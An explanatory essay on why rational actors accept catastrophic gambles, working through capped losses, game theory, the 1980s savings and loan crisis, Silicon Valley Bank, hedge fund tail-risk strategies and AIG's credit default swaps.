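# Why rational actors accept catastrophic risks: banking, nuclear deterrence, technology and AI

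## Why a rational actor can take a gamble that is bad for everyone

Banks, governments and companies sometimes accept a small chance of a disaster far larger than anything they stand to gain. This can be a mistake, but it can also be rational in the sense used by economists and decision theorists, which means choosing whatever has the highest expected payoff by the actor's own beliefs and values. An actor can be rational in this sense without being wise or caring about other people. A gamble can therefore be rational for the actor that takes it and still be ruinous, on average, for everyone it affects taken together. The explanation draws on the economics of accidents and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

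### Expected value, tail risk and uncertainty

Expected value is the average a gamble would yield over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 units in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages out at 4, so the walker takes the umbrella. If the values are instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for leaving it on a dry day, and 2 for leaving it on a wet one, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4, so the walker leaves it. An actor's choice therefore depends on how much it values each outcome as well as on how it ranks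 them. Decision theorists call these units utility, and the theory does not require the actor to be selfish.

Maximising expected utility is the standard account of rational choice, though a contested one. Typical people do not conform to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), and some philosophers argue that one should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. That view matters for tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss, because an actor who treats a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero will ignore the size of the loss.

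Most large decisions, unlike the umbrella problem, don't come with a known probability. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases. The distinction matters less for a single decision than it may seem, since Knight thought that people turn their opinion into odds and act on those as they would on any others. He added that sensible people rarely treat one decision as wholly isolated, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many, but he made an exception for decisions that stake one's whole fortune or one's life. Catastrophic gambles are often of that kind, with no later chance to recover the loss.

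### One gamble, two answers

Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of gaining $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $2,000 million. Its expected value, in millions of dollars, is (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 2,000) = −10.1. But if the actor making the decision owns only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, and other people bear the remaining $1,950 million. The actor's own expected value is (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 50) = +9.4, so it should accept if it considers only its own gains and losses.

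This is a capped loss, meaning that the actor bears the damage only up to a limit and others bear the rest. Once the damage exceeds the cap, any further increase makes no difference to the actor's calculation. If the possible loss rises from 2,000 to 2 million, the expected total for everyone falls to about −20,000, while the actor's expected gain stays at +9.4. The cap doesn't have to be low. At these odds, the gamble appeals to any actor with less than 990 to lose, almost half of the original damage.

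Shavell (1986) formally modeled this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person or firm is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full for harm that a court holds it liable for. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In another, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

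The cap weakens precautions too. Write x for the cost of care, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L for the harm. The best level of care for everyone minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral actor whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little on care. In the gamble above, a safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would be worth about 10 to everyone together but only about 0.3 to the actor. If it costs 5, the actor will not buy it. An actor can even choose to cap its own losses. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who shields assets from accident victims by taking on senior debt, which lenders recover before the victims get anything. In the model, the entrepreneur takes on more of this debt than is good for society.

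Insurance would make the actor pay for the whole expected loss in advance, through the premium. A fair premium for full cover here is 20, which turns the actor's +9.4 into −10.1, so it will not buy the policy unless required to. Compulsory cover raises the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because someone else will pay for part of the loss. In Shavell's case, if insurers cannot tell how well the utility trains its plant operators, the insured utility has less reason to train them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they cannot.

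Results are a poor guide to whether a gamble like this was a good one. Over 50 rounds, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 100 actors each play 50 rounds, about 61 of them avoid disaster and gain 500 units each, even though the expected total for everyone was −505 per actor. A clean record is also weak evidence about the odds. If the chance of disaster were 0.4% per round, which would make the gamble good for everyone (+1.96 per round), an actor would have an 82% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a disaster, compared with 61% at 1%.

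### Four reasons to accept

An actor can have four different reasons for accepting a gamble whose total is negative, and real decisions often mix them.

- The loss falls on others. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. The 1,950 units beyond the actor's cap are one example, and the rubbish that a household tips into a shared lake is another.
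- Rivals will take the risk anyway. An actor that abstains while a competitor plays the same gamble gives up its 10 and still lives with the danger. It may even hurry, which is preemption: acting early because a rival might act first.
- The risk is useful as a threat. In brinkmanship a government deliberately raises a shared risk of disaster to make its opponent yield. The danger is then the point of the policy, where elsewhere it is a side effect.
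- The actor values the prize highly enough. If success is worth 25 to it instead of 10, the gamble comes to +4.75 even when the actor bears the full 2,000 itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bernoulli's example from 1738, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 and a pauper cannot.

### Three games

When an actor faces rivals or threats, calculating the odds and payoffs of a single gamble is not enough, because its best choice depends on what others do. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea now called a Nash equilibrium, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) set out the theory for players who each act independently, "without collaboration or communication". A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. It is stable because every actor is already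 playing its best response, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains, but it need not be good for any of them.

In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B takes the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
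| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A takes the risk | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by taking the risk and 3 by holding back. If B takes the risk, A gets 1 by taking it too and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by taking the risk whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to take the risk, which gives each of them 1 when both could have had 3.

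The earlier gamble becomes a prisoner's dilemma when several actors can play it and share the damage. Suppose there are four actors, and any disaster makes each of them lose 500 but harms no one outside the group. Playing raises an actor's own expected payoff by 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, whatever the others do, but lowers the expected payoff of each of the other three by 5. If nobody plays, everyone gets 0, but if all four play, each has an expected payoff of −10.1.

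People do not always play this way. In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession. The pair did not settle into constant defection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Nash, who had seen a draft of the report, pointed out that this left open what would be rational in a single round. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other, but after a catastrophe there may be no second round in which to do so.

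The stag hunt is importantly different because if one player shows restraint, the other does best by showing restraint too. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The numbers here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B takes the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A takes the risk | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

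Mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria, and everyone prefers mutual restraint. Restraint pays A 4 if B also holds back and 0 if B defects, while defecting pays A 3 either way, so A needs to be more than 75% confident in B to hold back. If A has no idea what B will do and treats both possibilities as equally likely, A expects only 2 from restraint and defects. Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups. If a single defector can spoil the outcome and each of A's ten partners independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. That is below the 75% A needs, so defecting is the better bet even though nobody in the group wants the bad equilibrium.

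In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve.

| Chicken | B yields | B holds course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A holds course | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The worst outcome comes if neither driver yields. There are two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and the drivers disagree about which it should be, so each has a motive to look committed. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B holds course with probability q, A expects −q from yielding and (1 − q) − 100q from holding course, and these are equal when q is 1%. If both drivers hold course with that probability, they crash once in 10,000 encounters on average. If the crash were ten times worse, that would fall to once in a million. A worse crash therefore makes the drivers more cautious, whereas a worse catastrophe made no difference to the actor whose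 losses are capped. It also gives more bargaining power to a driver who seems unable to swerve.

### The planner's benchmark

None of the three tables includes bystanders. To judge what would be best with everybody included, Shavell asked what a "benevolent dictator" would do, and concluded that the dictator would allow an activity only if its benefit exceeded the expected harm, given the efficient level of care. Economists often make this kind of judgment by imagining a planner who counts everyone's losses.

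Such a planner still accepts some danger. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2,000, the planner accepts the gamble as long as the probability of disaster is below about 0.5% (10 divided by 2,010). The actor whose loss is capped at 50 accepts it up to nearly 17% (10 divided by 60). At any probability between those two figures, the gamble is rational for the actor but bad for everyone together.

Adding up losses across people requires comparing their utilities. If utility measures one person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare Alice's with Bob's, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Measuring losses in money is a rough way around this problem, but it works less well for deaths. Shavell's dictator could also ignore people's dislike of risk, because he could insure them fully against accidents. But that insurance requires someone unharmed who can pay, and a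 disaster that strikes everyone at once leaves no such person. The simple expected loss therefore probably understates how firmly a planner should resist such a disaster.

### Error, fraud and false belief

The usual objection to this kind of explanation is that many disasters have simpler causes. Somebody blundered or lied, or the people in charge sincerely thought the odds were better than they were.

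False belief is a difficult case because it is compatible with rationality as defined here. An actor that would bear the full 2,000 itself, but puts the chance of disaster at 0.4%, accepts the gamble rationally. Its incentives are sound, but its estimate is wrong. Knight gives a reason to expect many such errors. He thought the typical person has "an inveterate belief" in his own luck, strongest where the outcome depends on his own judgment. In cases of fraud, the person who hides a danger may be calculating very well, but the people he deceives never agreed to the gamble they are in.

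One way to separate the explanations is to ask what the actor would have done knowing the correct odds. If the true chance is 1%, an actor who was mistaken about the odds would stop on learning this, while one whose losses are capped would carry on. The evidence seldom settles the question, because people who profit from a gamble have a strong motive to believe it is safe, and under Knight's uncertainty there may be no agreed figure. The objection still applies to every case that follows, from the savings and loans of the 1980s to the AI companies of 2026. Testing each case against it means asking what the decision-makers knew, who withheld what information from them, and whether better information would have changed their choice.

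## Insolvent savings and loans in the 1980s

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took in people's savings and lent the money as home mortgages. The mortgages had fixed interest rates for many years, but depositors could move their money whenever they found a better rate. When interest rates climbed to record levels around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages earned. The mortgages also lost value. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives the example of a $100,000 loan paying 8% that might be worth only $80,000 after market rates rose. A thrift that had funded the loan with deposits still owed depositors the full $100,000.

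By the end of 1982, 415 savings and loans, or thrifts, holding almost a third of the industry's assets were insolvent, meaning that they owed more than they owned. An ordinary company in that position soon runs out of lenders, but depositors kept their money in the thrifts because a government fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), guaranteed it. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost the fund about $25 billion, but it had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The government therefore let the thrifts stay open and loosened the rules so that they could earn enough to become solvent again.

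### What deregulation allowed

A 1980 law raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let federally chartered thrifts lend to developers for buying land and building on it. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the limit on loan size relative to property value, so a thrift could lend a developer the whole appraised value of a project. Together, the two laws also ended the ceilings on deposit interest, so a thrift could grow just by offering a higher rate.

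The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, cut the minimum capital that owners had to keep in the business from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. New thrifts had 20 years to reach even that level, so $2 million of capital could support $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. The Board also dropped a rule requiring shareholder-owned thrifts to have at least 400 shareholders, which allowed a single property developer to own one.

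### The gamble for resurrection

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 95 and insured deposits of 100. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 5. The owners could instead put everything into a project that has a 20% chance of returning 130 and an 80% chance of returning 60. The project returns 74 on average, which is 21 less than the assets are worth today.

| | Close today | Expected result of the gamble |
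| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | 0 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Insurer | −5 | 0.8 × −40 = −32 |
| Both together | −5 | −26 |

The owners gain 6 and the insurer's expected loss grows by 27. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It is an extreme case of a capped loss, because the owners have nothing left to lose.

A lender without insurance would refuse to fund this project, or would charge enough to eliminate the owners' 6. Insured depositors have no reason to ask what a thrift does with their money, so deposit insurance creates moral hazard. The owners' stake can also deter them from gambling. With assets of 110, they would own 10 and would turn the gamble down. But they would accept it whenever their stake was below 6, so even a solvent thrift with assets of 104 would gamble.

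The theory of options explains why owners in this position like risk. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The owners of a thrift with assets A and deposits D are in a similar position. They receive A − D if that is positive and nothing if it is negative, in which case the insurer pays D − A. Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) cites the economist Robert Merton for analyzing deposit insurance this way.

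An option becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens. Suppose deposits are 100. If the assets are certain to be worth 95, the owners' equity is worth 0. If the assets are equally likely to be worth 85 or 105, their average value is still 95, but the equity is worth 2.5. If they are equally likely to be worth 55 or 135, the equity is worth 17.5. Across these three cases, the insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 7.5 to 22.5. The owners' expected payoff minus the insurer's expected loss always equals the average value of the assets minus the deposits. If extra volatility leaves that average unchanged, the owners' entire gain comes from the insurer.

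Much of what the thrifts did after 1982 fits this account. Their assets grew by 56% in three years, more than twice the rate at banks, and they shifted money from home mortgages into property development. The gamble harmed competitors as well as the insurer. Insolvent thrifts had to offer higher interest than solvent ones to attract deposits, and in Texas they bid rates up so far that even well-capitalised banks paid about half a percentage point extra. The FDIC also describes careful banks copying the thrifts' loose lending terms to keep their customers.

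By waiting, the government was also betting that interest rates would fall. A sharp fall in rates returned many traditional thrifts to profit in 1983, but thrifts with 35% of the industry's assets remained insolvent. William Black, a former thrift regulator, argued in the discussion printed with Akerlof and Romer's paper that the insurance fund was itself insolvent, and that this gave its managers the same motive to take excessive risks.

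### Looting

Akerlof and Romer thought that gambling could not explain the behavior of many failed thrifts. Some didn't check the information on loan applications, or even ask borrowers to fill them out. An owner who hopes a successful loan will rescue the thrift has reason to care whether the borrower can repay it. These owners acted as if future losses were somebody else's problem, and Akerlof and Romer concluded that many had found it better to take a certain gain from the thrift and let it fail than to gamble.

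Their model compares V\*, the most that the thrift is truly worth if its owners run it well, with M\*, the most that they can pay themselves before it fails. The owners run the thrift properly unless M\* is greater than V\*, in which case they pay themselves M\* and default, even if the thrift was healthy to begin with. When the owners also use fraud, M\* is what they can extract minus the expected cost of lawsuits and prosecution. Looting differs sharply from gambling for resurrection, in which owners hope the thrift survives, because the model contains no uncertainty and looters do better if the thrift goes bankrupt.

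The most the owners can withdraw (M\*) can exceed the most the thrift could be worth to them (V\*) only if the accounts overstate its value. Suppose the owners put in 3, take deposits of 97 at 10% interest, and have to keep capital of 3. The best honest investment earns 10%, which would make the thrift worth 3.3 after a year (110 − 106.7). Instead, they choose a loan that appears to earn 14%. The books then show assets of 114 and a net worth of 7.3, so the owners can legally withdraw 4.3 and leave the required 3. That is more than the 3.3 they could have made honestly. If the project behind the loan is really worth 70, the owners' 4.3 eventually costs the insurer 41. In general, looting pays when the reported return exceeds the best honest return by more than the capital requirement, which was very small in the 1980s.

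Construction loans made it easy to report such returns. In an FDIC example, a developer needs $1 million for two years, at 12% annual interest and with a 4% fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and keeps the extra $280,000 in reserve to pay itself the interest and fee. It books its own money as income, and the developer cannot miss a payment until the reserve runs out. Many of these loans also gave the thrift no claim on the developer's personal wealth.

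### The evidence from Texas

Empire Savings and Loan, in the Dallas suburb of Mesquite, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. According to Akerlof and Romer, a group of developers and thrift owners traded land among themselves at higher and higher prices, which gave a friendly appraiser evidence to justify larger loans. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer" with a presentable financial statement.

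Akerlof and Romer compared Dallas with Houston. By 1983, a fifth of the office space in each city was empty. Builders in Houston responded by cutting new construction from 29 million square feet that year to 3.5 million in 1985. In Dallas and Fort Worth, construction rose from 15 million to an estimated 20 million over the same period, and another 14 million followed in 1986, when almost a third of the offices were vacant. A Dallas property executive complained in 1985 that lenders were financing new buildings for developers who already had empty ones. Texas thrifts increased their assets by 99% between 1982 and 1986, compared with 27% for the state's commercial banks.

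This shows that something had gone badly wrong with lending in Dallas, but not what. The gambler in the worked example above accepts an 80% chance of failure, and an office block in a half-empty district might carry that risk. But the false land prices at Empire are harder to explain as a gamble.

Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8% of thrifts owned by shareholders failed, compared with 8.1% of mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors. This gap doesn't show whether looting or gambling was responsible, because managers of mutuals had little to gain from either. Akerlof and Romer estimated that the failed thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud cost $54 billion, which they called an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. It left out some thrifts for lack of figures, but it may also have included losses carried forward from the 1970s.

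The economists Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw discussed "Looting" when it appeared, and both had doubts. Hall noticed that it describes at length how thrifts exaggerated their income but says little about how the owners got the money out. Its account of Empire never says what the owners received. He thought carelessness could explain much of the loss, and compared the FSLIC's approach to handing a stranger one's Visa card and not checking how he used it. Mankiw argued that looting and gambling go together, since a sensible gambler takes out what he can in case the gamble fails. He also doubted that anyone can tell afterwards whether a gamble had poor odds or no chance at all. If the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, he suggested, the Texas thrift owners might have been seen as heroes.

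Mankiw's test for looting was whether the owners of failed thrifts were still rich, and the paper didn't persuade him that they were. Plain error may also explain some of the failures. The FDIC concluded that most thrifts were not riddled with fraud, but that few had managers who understood construction lending. Better information would have changed how those managers lent, but it would not have changed the lending of gamblers or looters. Deregulation had made the business attractive to both gamblers and looters.

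### The bill and the reforms

The FDIC puts the final cost at just over $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, found earlier published figures ranging from under $100 billion to $500 billion. Comparing $160 billion with the $25 billion estimate for 1983 exaggerates the cost of delay, because the unpaid debt also gathered interest for a decade. Akerlof and Romer made a fairer comparison. They calculated that the clean-up would have cost slightly less than $60 billion in 1993 dollars, instead of the actual $140 billion, if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals after 1982.

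In 1989 Congress abolished both the Bank Board and the FSLIC and provided the money to close insolvent thrifts. The interest premium on deposits fell quickly once regulators could act. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 was meant to keep future owners from reaching the point where they have nothing to lose. It requires regulators to restrict a bank in stages as its capital declines, and normally to close it within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of assets.

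Closing a bank before it is insolvent makes sense because the owners in the earlier example would gamble with any stake below 6. By the same arithmetic, a trigger at 2% comes rather late, so higher capital requirements are also needed to discourage gambling. The rule also depends on measuring capital correctly. In the 1980s, the Bank Board could not act until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own lenient accounting rules.

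### Silicon Valley Bank

Interest rates rose sharply again in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and bonds and mortgages lost value as they had 40 years earlier. A bank can protect itself with a hedge, such as a contract that pays out when rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies in California, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

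The hedges had gained value as rates rose, so a bank could sell them at a profit. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of an earlier version of this research, the sale left the bank exposed to any further rise. Shareholders would keep the gains if rates fell, while creditors and the FDIC would bear most of the losses if rates rose.

The accounts of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) hid how little its shareholders had left to lose. A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures may record the bond at cost and mention the market loss only in a footnote. At the end of 2021, SVB had classified 78% of its securities this way. By September 2022, its unrecorded losses on them had reached $16 billion, equal to its entire core capital. SVB collapsed in March 2023 after news spread that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days, as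 *Do Banks Hedge the Risk of Fixed Income Security Holdings* reports.

SVB was an extreme case, but other banks had behaved similarly. *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that more than three quarters of banks reporting on interest rate swaps, a common hedge, made no material use of them. The later paper by Granja and colleagues, revised in June 2025, found that banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to cut their hedges during 2022. Banks also moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into the held-to-maturity category in 2021 and 2022, which kept about $175 billion of losses off their balance sheets. Weak banks were especially likely to do this, though less so when only a national regulator supervised them.

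Uninsured depositors ought to watch a bank more closely than insured ones do, so SVB's shareholders could not rely on deposit insurance alone. Granja and colleagues model the shareholders as gambling that no run will happen. Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and deposits of 100, but its customers accept such low interest that keeping them is worth another 15. If they stay, the equity is worth 5. If enough of them expect the others to leave, they all leave, the 15 vanishes and the bank fails. Adding 10 of new capital would remove the danger. If the chance of a run is 5%, removing it is worth only 0.25 to the shareholders, and they will refuse if raising the money costs them 0.5. The new capital would also save the depositors or their insurer an expected 0.5, so the total benefit of 0.75 exceeds the cost and the bank should raise the capital.

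We don't know whether SVB's managers reasoned this way. The 2023 paper put a question mark after "Gambling for Resurrection" in its title, and in the revised version Granja and colleagues only "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling. Managers who wrongly expected rates to fall, or who trusted their depositors to stay, would also have sold their hedges. Brigida and Maceyka (2025), in *Hedging Deposit Run Risk Prior to the 2023 Regional Banking Crisis*, found no evidence that banks had managed the risk of a run before the crisis. That finding is equally consistent with a deliberate gamble and with banks never having thought about a run.

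## AIG and the banks before the 2008 crisis

At the start of 2005, American International Group (AIG) had a great deal to lose, unlike the thrift owners of the 1980s, who gambled for resurrection because they had nothing left. It was one of the largest insurers in the world, and Standard & Poor's had given it the top credit rating since 1983. In September 2008 the US government lent it $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy. It needed the loan mainly because of contracts that one subsidiary had sold.

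Economists have explained how a firm that is nowhere near insolvency can come to accept a catastrophic risk. An employee can collect bonuses for years by insuring other people against a rare disaster, because the premiums look like profit until the disaster comes. A bank can also prefer to take the same risk as its competitors, because a government that would let one bank fail may rescue several that fail at once.

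### Looking skilled by selling disaster insurance

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, asked how much money a manager with no talent could make running a hedge fund, a private fund that need not tell investors what it owns. The manager usually charges 1% to 2% of the fund every year, plus 20% of any gain above a benchmark.

Suppose such a manager starts the year with $100 million. He sells options that oblige the fund to pay $111.1 million if an event with a 10% chance occurs, such as a sharp fall in share prices. The fair price of the options is a tenth of the payout, or $11.1 million, so the fund now holds $111.1 million, exactly enough to cover the payout. If the event does not occur, the options expire and the fund has gained 11.1%, plus whatever its money earned in the meantime. If the event does occur, the fund pays out everything. The average result is 0.9 × $111.1 million,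 or $100 million, which is what the fund started with, so the manager has added no value.

The chance of surviving five years this way is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A fund that survives has grown to $169 million, and its investors see a manager who beat the benchmark by 11.1% five years in a row. His fees are 2% of the fund and 20% of the gain, which earns him $4.4 million in the first good year alone. He keeps these fees even when the fund collapses and he loses his job.

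Foster and Young proved a general version of this. An unskilled manager has some chance of reproducing any series of yearly returns at or above the benchmark that a skilled manager might produce, without knowing how the skilled manager does it. That chance is at least 1 divided by the product of all the x's, where x is one plus the excess return in a given year (1.111 in the example). The figure is a minimum because sellers of this kind of option usually get slightly more than the true odds justify. Under any contract without penalties, the unskilled manager's expected fee, as a share of his expected returns, is also at least as large as the skilled manager's.

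In Foster and Young's main example, a skilled manager starts with $100 million, beats a 5% bond by 10% a year for ten years, and earns over $80 million in fees. The mimic's expected fees are about $40 million. He may sincerely believe that he can outsmart the market, but Foster and Young point out that his investors fare about the same whether he is sincere or a crook.

The proof assumes that prices move smoothly, which is least true in a crash. In *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* (2022), Chondrogiannis and colleagues modeled prices that can jump and found that one-sided bonuses still create a conflict of interest between the manager and the investor.

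### Why deferred pay and clawbacks do not suffice

Making the manager wait for his bonus, an obvious remedy, would cut his expected pay by less than a fifth. Suppose he gets no annual fees, only a single bonus of 20% of the total gain after five years. If the fund survives, the gain is $69.4 million and his bonus is $13.9 million. The fund has a 59% chance of surviving, so his expected bonus is $8.2 million, compared with about $10 million from annual bonuses. The difference is this small because the growth of a surviving fund makes up for most of the risk that the fund will fail.

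In Foster and Young's ten-year version, the fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving. They put the expected bonus at $43.3 million, but by their own formula that is the bonus if the fund survives. The expected bonus is about $16.7 million, plus the management fees collected while the fund operates. That is still a lot for a manager with no skill, so correcting the error doesn't make the remedy work.

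Many funds have a "high-water mark", meaning they pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This rule has no effect here, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Requiring the manager to invest his own money works little better. If he has $10 million in the fund, he has a 59% chance of seeing it grow to $16.9 million and a 41% chance of losing it, which averages $10 million. A fair bet does not deter a manager who cares only about averages, and a risk-averse one can spread the risk over several funds or hedge his stake elsewhere.

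A clawback, which takes money back from the manager if things go wrong, also drives off the skilled manager if it is big enough to drive off a risk-neutral mimic. Suppose the manager must lock up $20 million for the five years to make sure he can pay. The mimic has a 41% chance of losing the deposit, for an expected loss of $8.2 million, and a 59% chance of earning the bonus, so he will take the job only if the bonus is above $13.9 million. The skilled manager could have made $13.9 million by investing the $20 million himself, so he also needs a bonus above that amount. The two thresholds are the same whatever the size of the deposit.

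In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using their past returns alone. Deferral and clawbacks reduce the temptation, but can't remove it unless investors can also see the manager's positions. An investor would learn more from seeing that the fund sells $111 million of disaster options every January than from five years of its returns. In *The Not-So-Real-McCoy*, Foster and Young (2008) therefore call far greater transparency the only solution. Disclosure has to be detailed to work, because a manager can disguise the same bet inside a more complicated position.

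Igor Makarov and Guillaume Plantin are less pessimistic about contracts. Their paper, *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, models managers who could trade honestly but take on hidden tail risk to look better than they are. Long-term contracts can deter them if the payment dates shift with their cumulative results. Keeping out managers with no skill at all is a different problem, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

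### What AIG Financial Products sold

AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and in return covers the buyer's loss if a bond or loan defaults. Many of AIGFP's swaps covered collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of bonds, often backed by home loans, that a bank divides into layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, then each layer above it in turn. AIGFP insured the top, "super-senior" layer, which loses money only after losses have reached a lower layer that itself had the highest credit rating.

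AIG's own credit rating made the business possible. Gene Park, a managing director at AIGFP, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry that reported in 2011, that the unit looked for deals that were "virtually riskless" and paid a small premium. He also said that nobody wants to buy disaster protection from a seller who may not be around afterwards. European banks also bought swaps because their regulators let them hold less capital if they did.

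The fee was about 0.12% of the insured amount per year, or roughly $86 million a year on the $72 billion of swaps that caused most of the damage. At that price, the business breaks even if the chance of losing the whole amount is about 1 in 830 per year. AIGFP put the chance of no loss on the safest layers at 99.85%. Insurers must set money aside for claims on ordinary policies, but the law didn't treat swaps as insurance, and AIGFP set nothing aside for a fall in the value of the CDOs.

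AIGFP's results followed the same pattern as the imaginary fund's. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *June Oversight Report* (2010), its annual operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5 billion, twice its total net income since 1994. It had $527 billion of credit default swaps at the peak, but 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts drove the losses. Those contracts covered $72 billion of CDOs built from a mixture of assets, and about $55 billion of that had some exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Most of the other contracts caused little trouble. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, prepared for the former chief executive Hank Greenberg, who had an obvious interest in the matter, cites an AIGFP official's statement that the swaps on corporate loans had caused no material losses by September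 2008.

AIG ran out of cash before it had paid out on many defaults. Its contracts required it to post collateral if the insured CDOs fell in market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. If a CDO layer with a face value of 100 fell to 70, AIG might owe the buyer 30 in collateral immediately, even though every payment on that layer had arrived on time. Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion in July 2007, as ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) recounts. By the summer of 2008, the demands had reached tens of billions of dollars. These demands put pressure on AIG's credit rating, which led to further demands.

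AIG also had large losses outside AIGFP. Another part of the company lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurers and invested the cash it received as security in mortgage bonds. By the end of September 2008, that portfolio of about $40 billion was worth $23.5 billion, and the borrowers could ask for their cash back at short notice. Still, the Congressional Oversight Panel thought that AIGFP's losses alone would probably have brought the company down. AIGFP's swaps on mixed CDOs accounted for about $19 billion of AIG's almost $25 billion loss in the third quarter of 2008, according to SIGTARP's *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), an audit by the inspector general for the bailout.

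Total government assistance to AIG reached $182 billion. The House Oversight Committee counted $62.1 billion in payments to the buyers of AIG's swaps. The Congressional Oversight Panel complained that the government had not required these buyers to share the losses as a condition of the rescue, so sophisticated banks received full payment on contracts that a bankrupt AIG could not have honored. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion, but the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion for itself and the Federal Reserve. Despite this gain, the public had carried an enormous risk of loss without compensation.

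### Pay at AIGFP

The bonus pool at the London operation that ran the swaps business was 30% of new earnings, and Joseph Cassano, AIGFP's chief executive, decided how to divide it. A shareholder lawsuit reported by Courthouse News similarly alleges that top managers received 30% of operating earnings. A 30% share of $86 million in annual fees would be about $26 million, before expenses, for every year without a loss. Cassano received more than $280 million over eight years, according to Representative Henry Waxman's opening statement in *Oversight Committee Holds Hearing on the Causes and Effects of the AIG Bailout* (2008), published by Nancy Pelosi's office.

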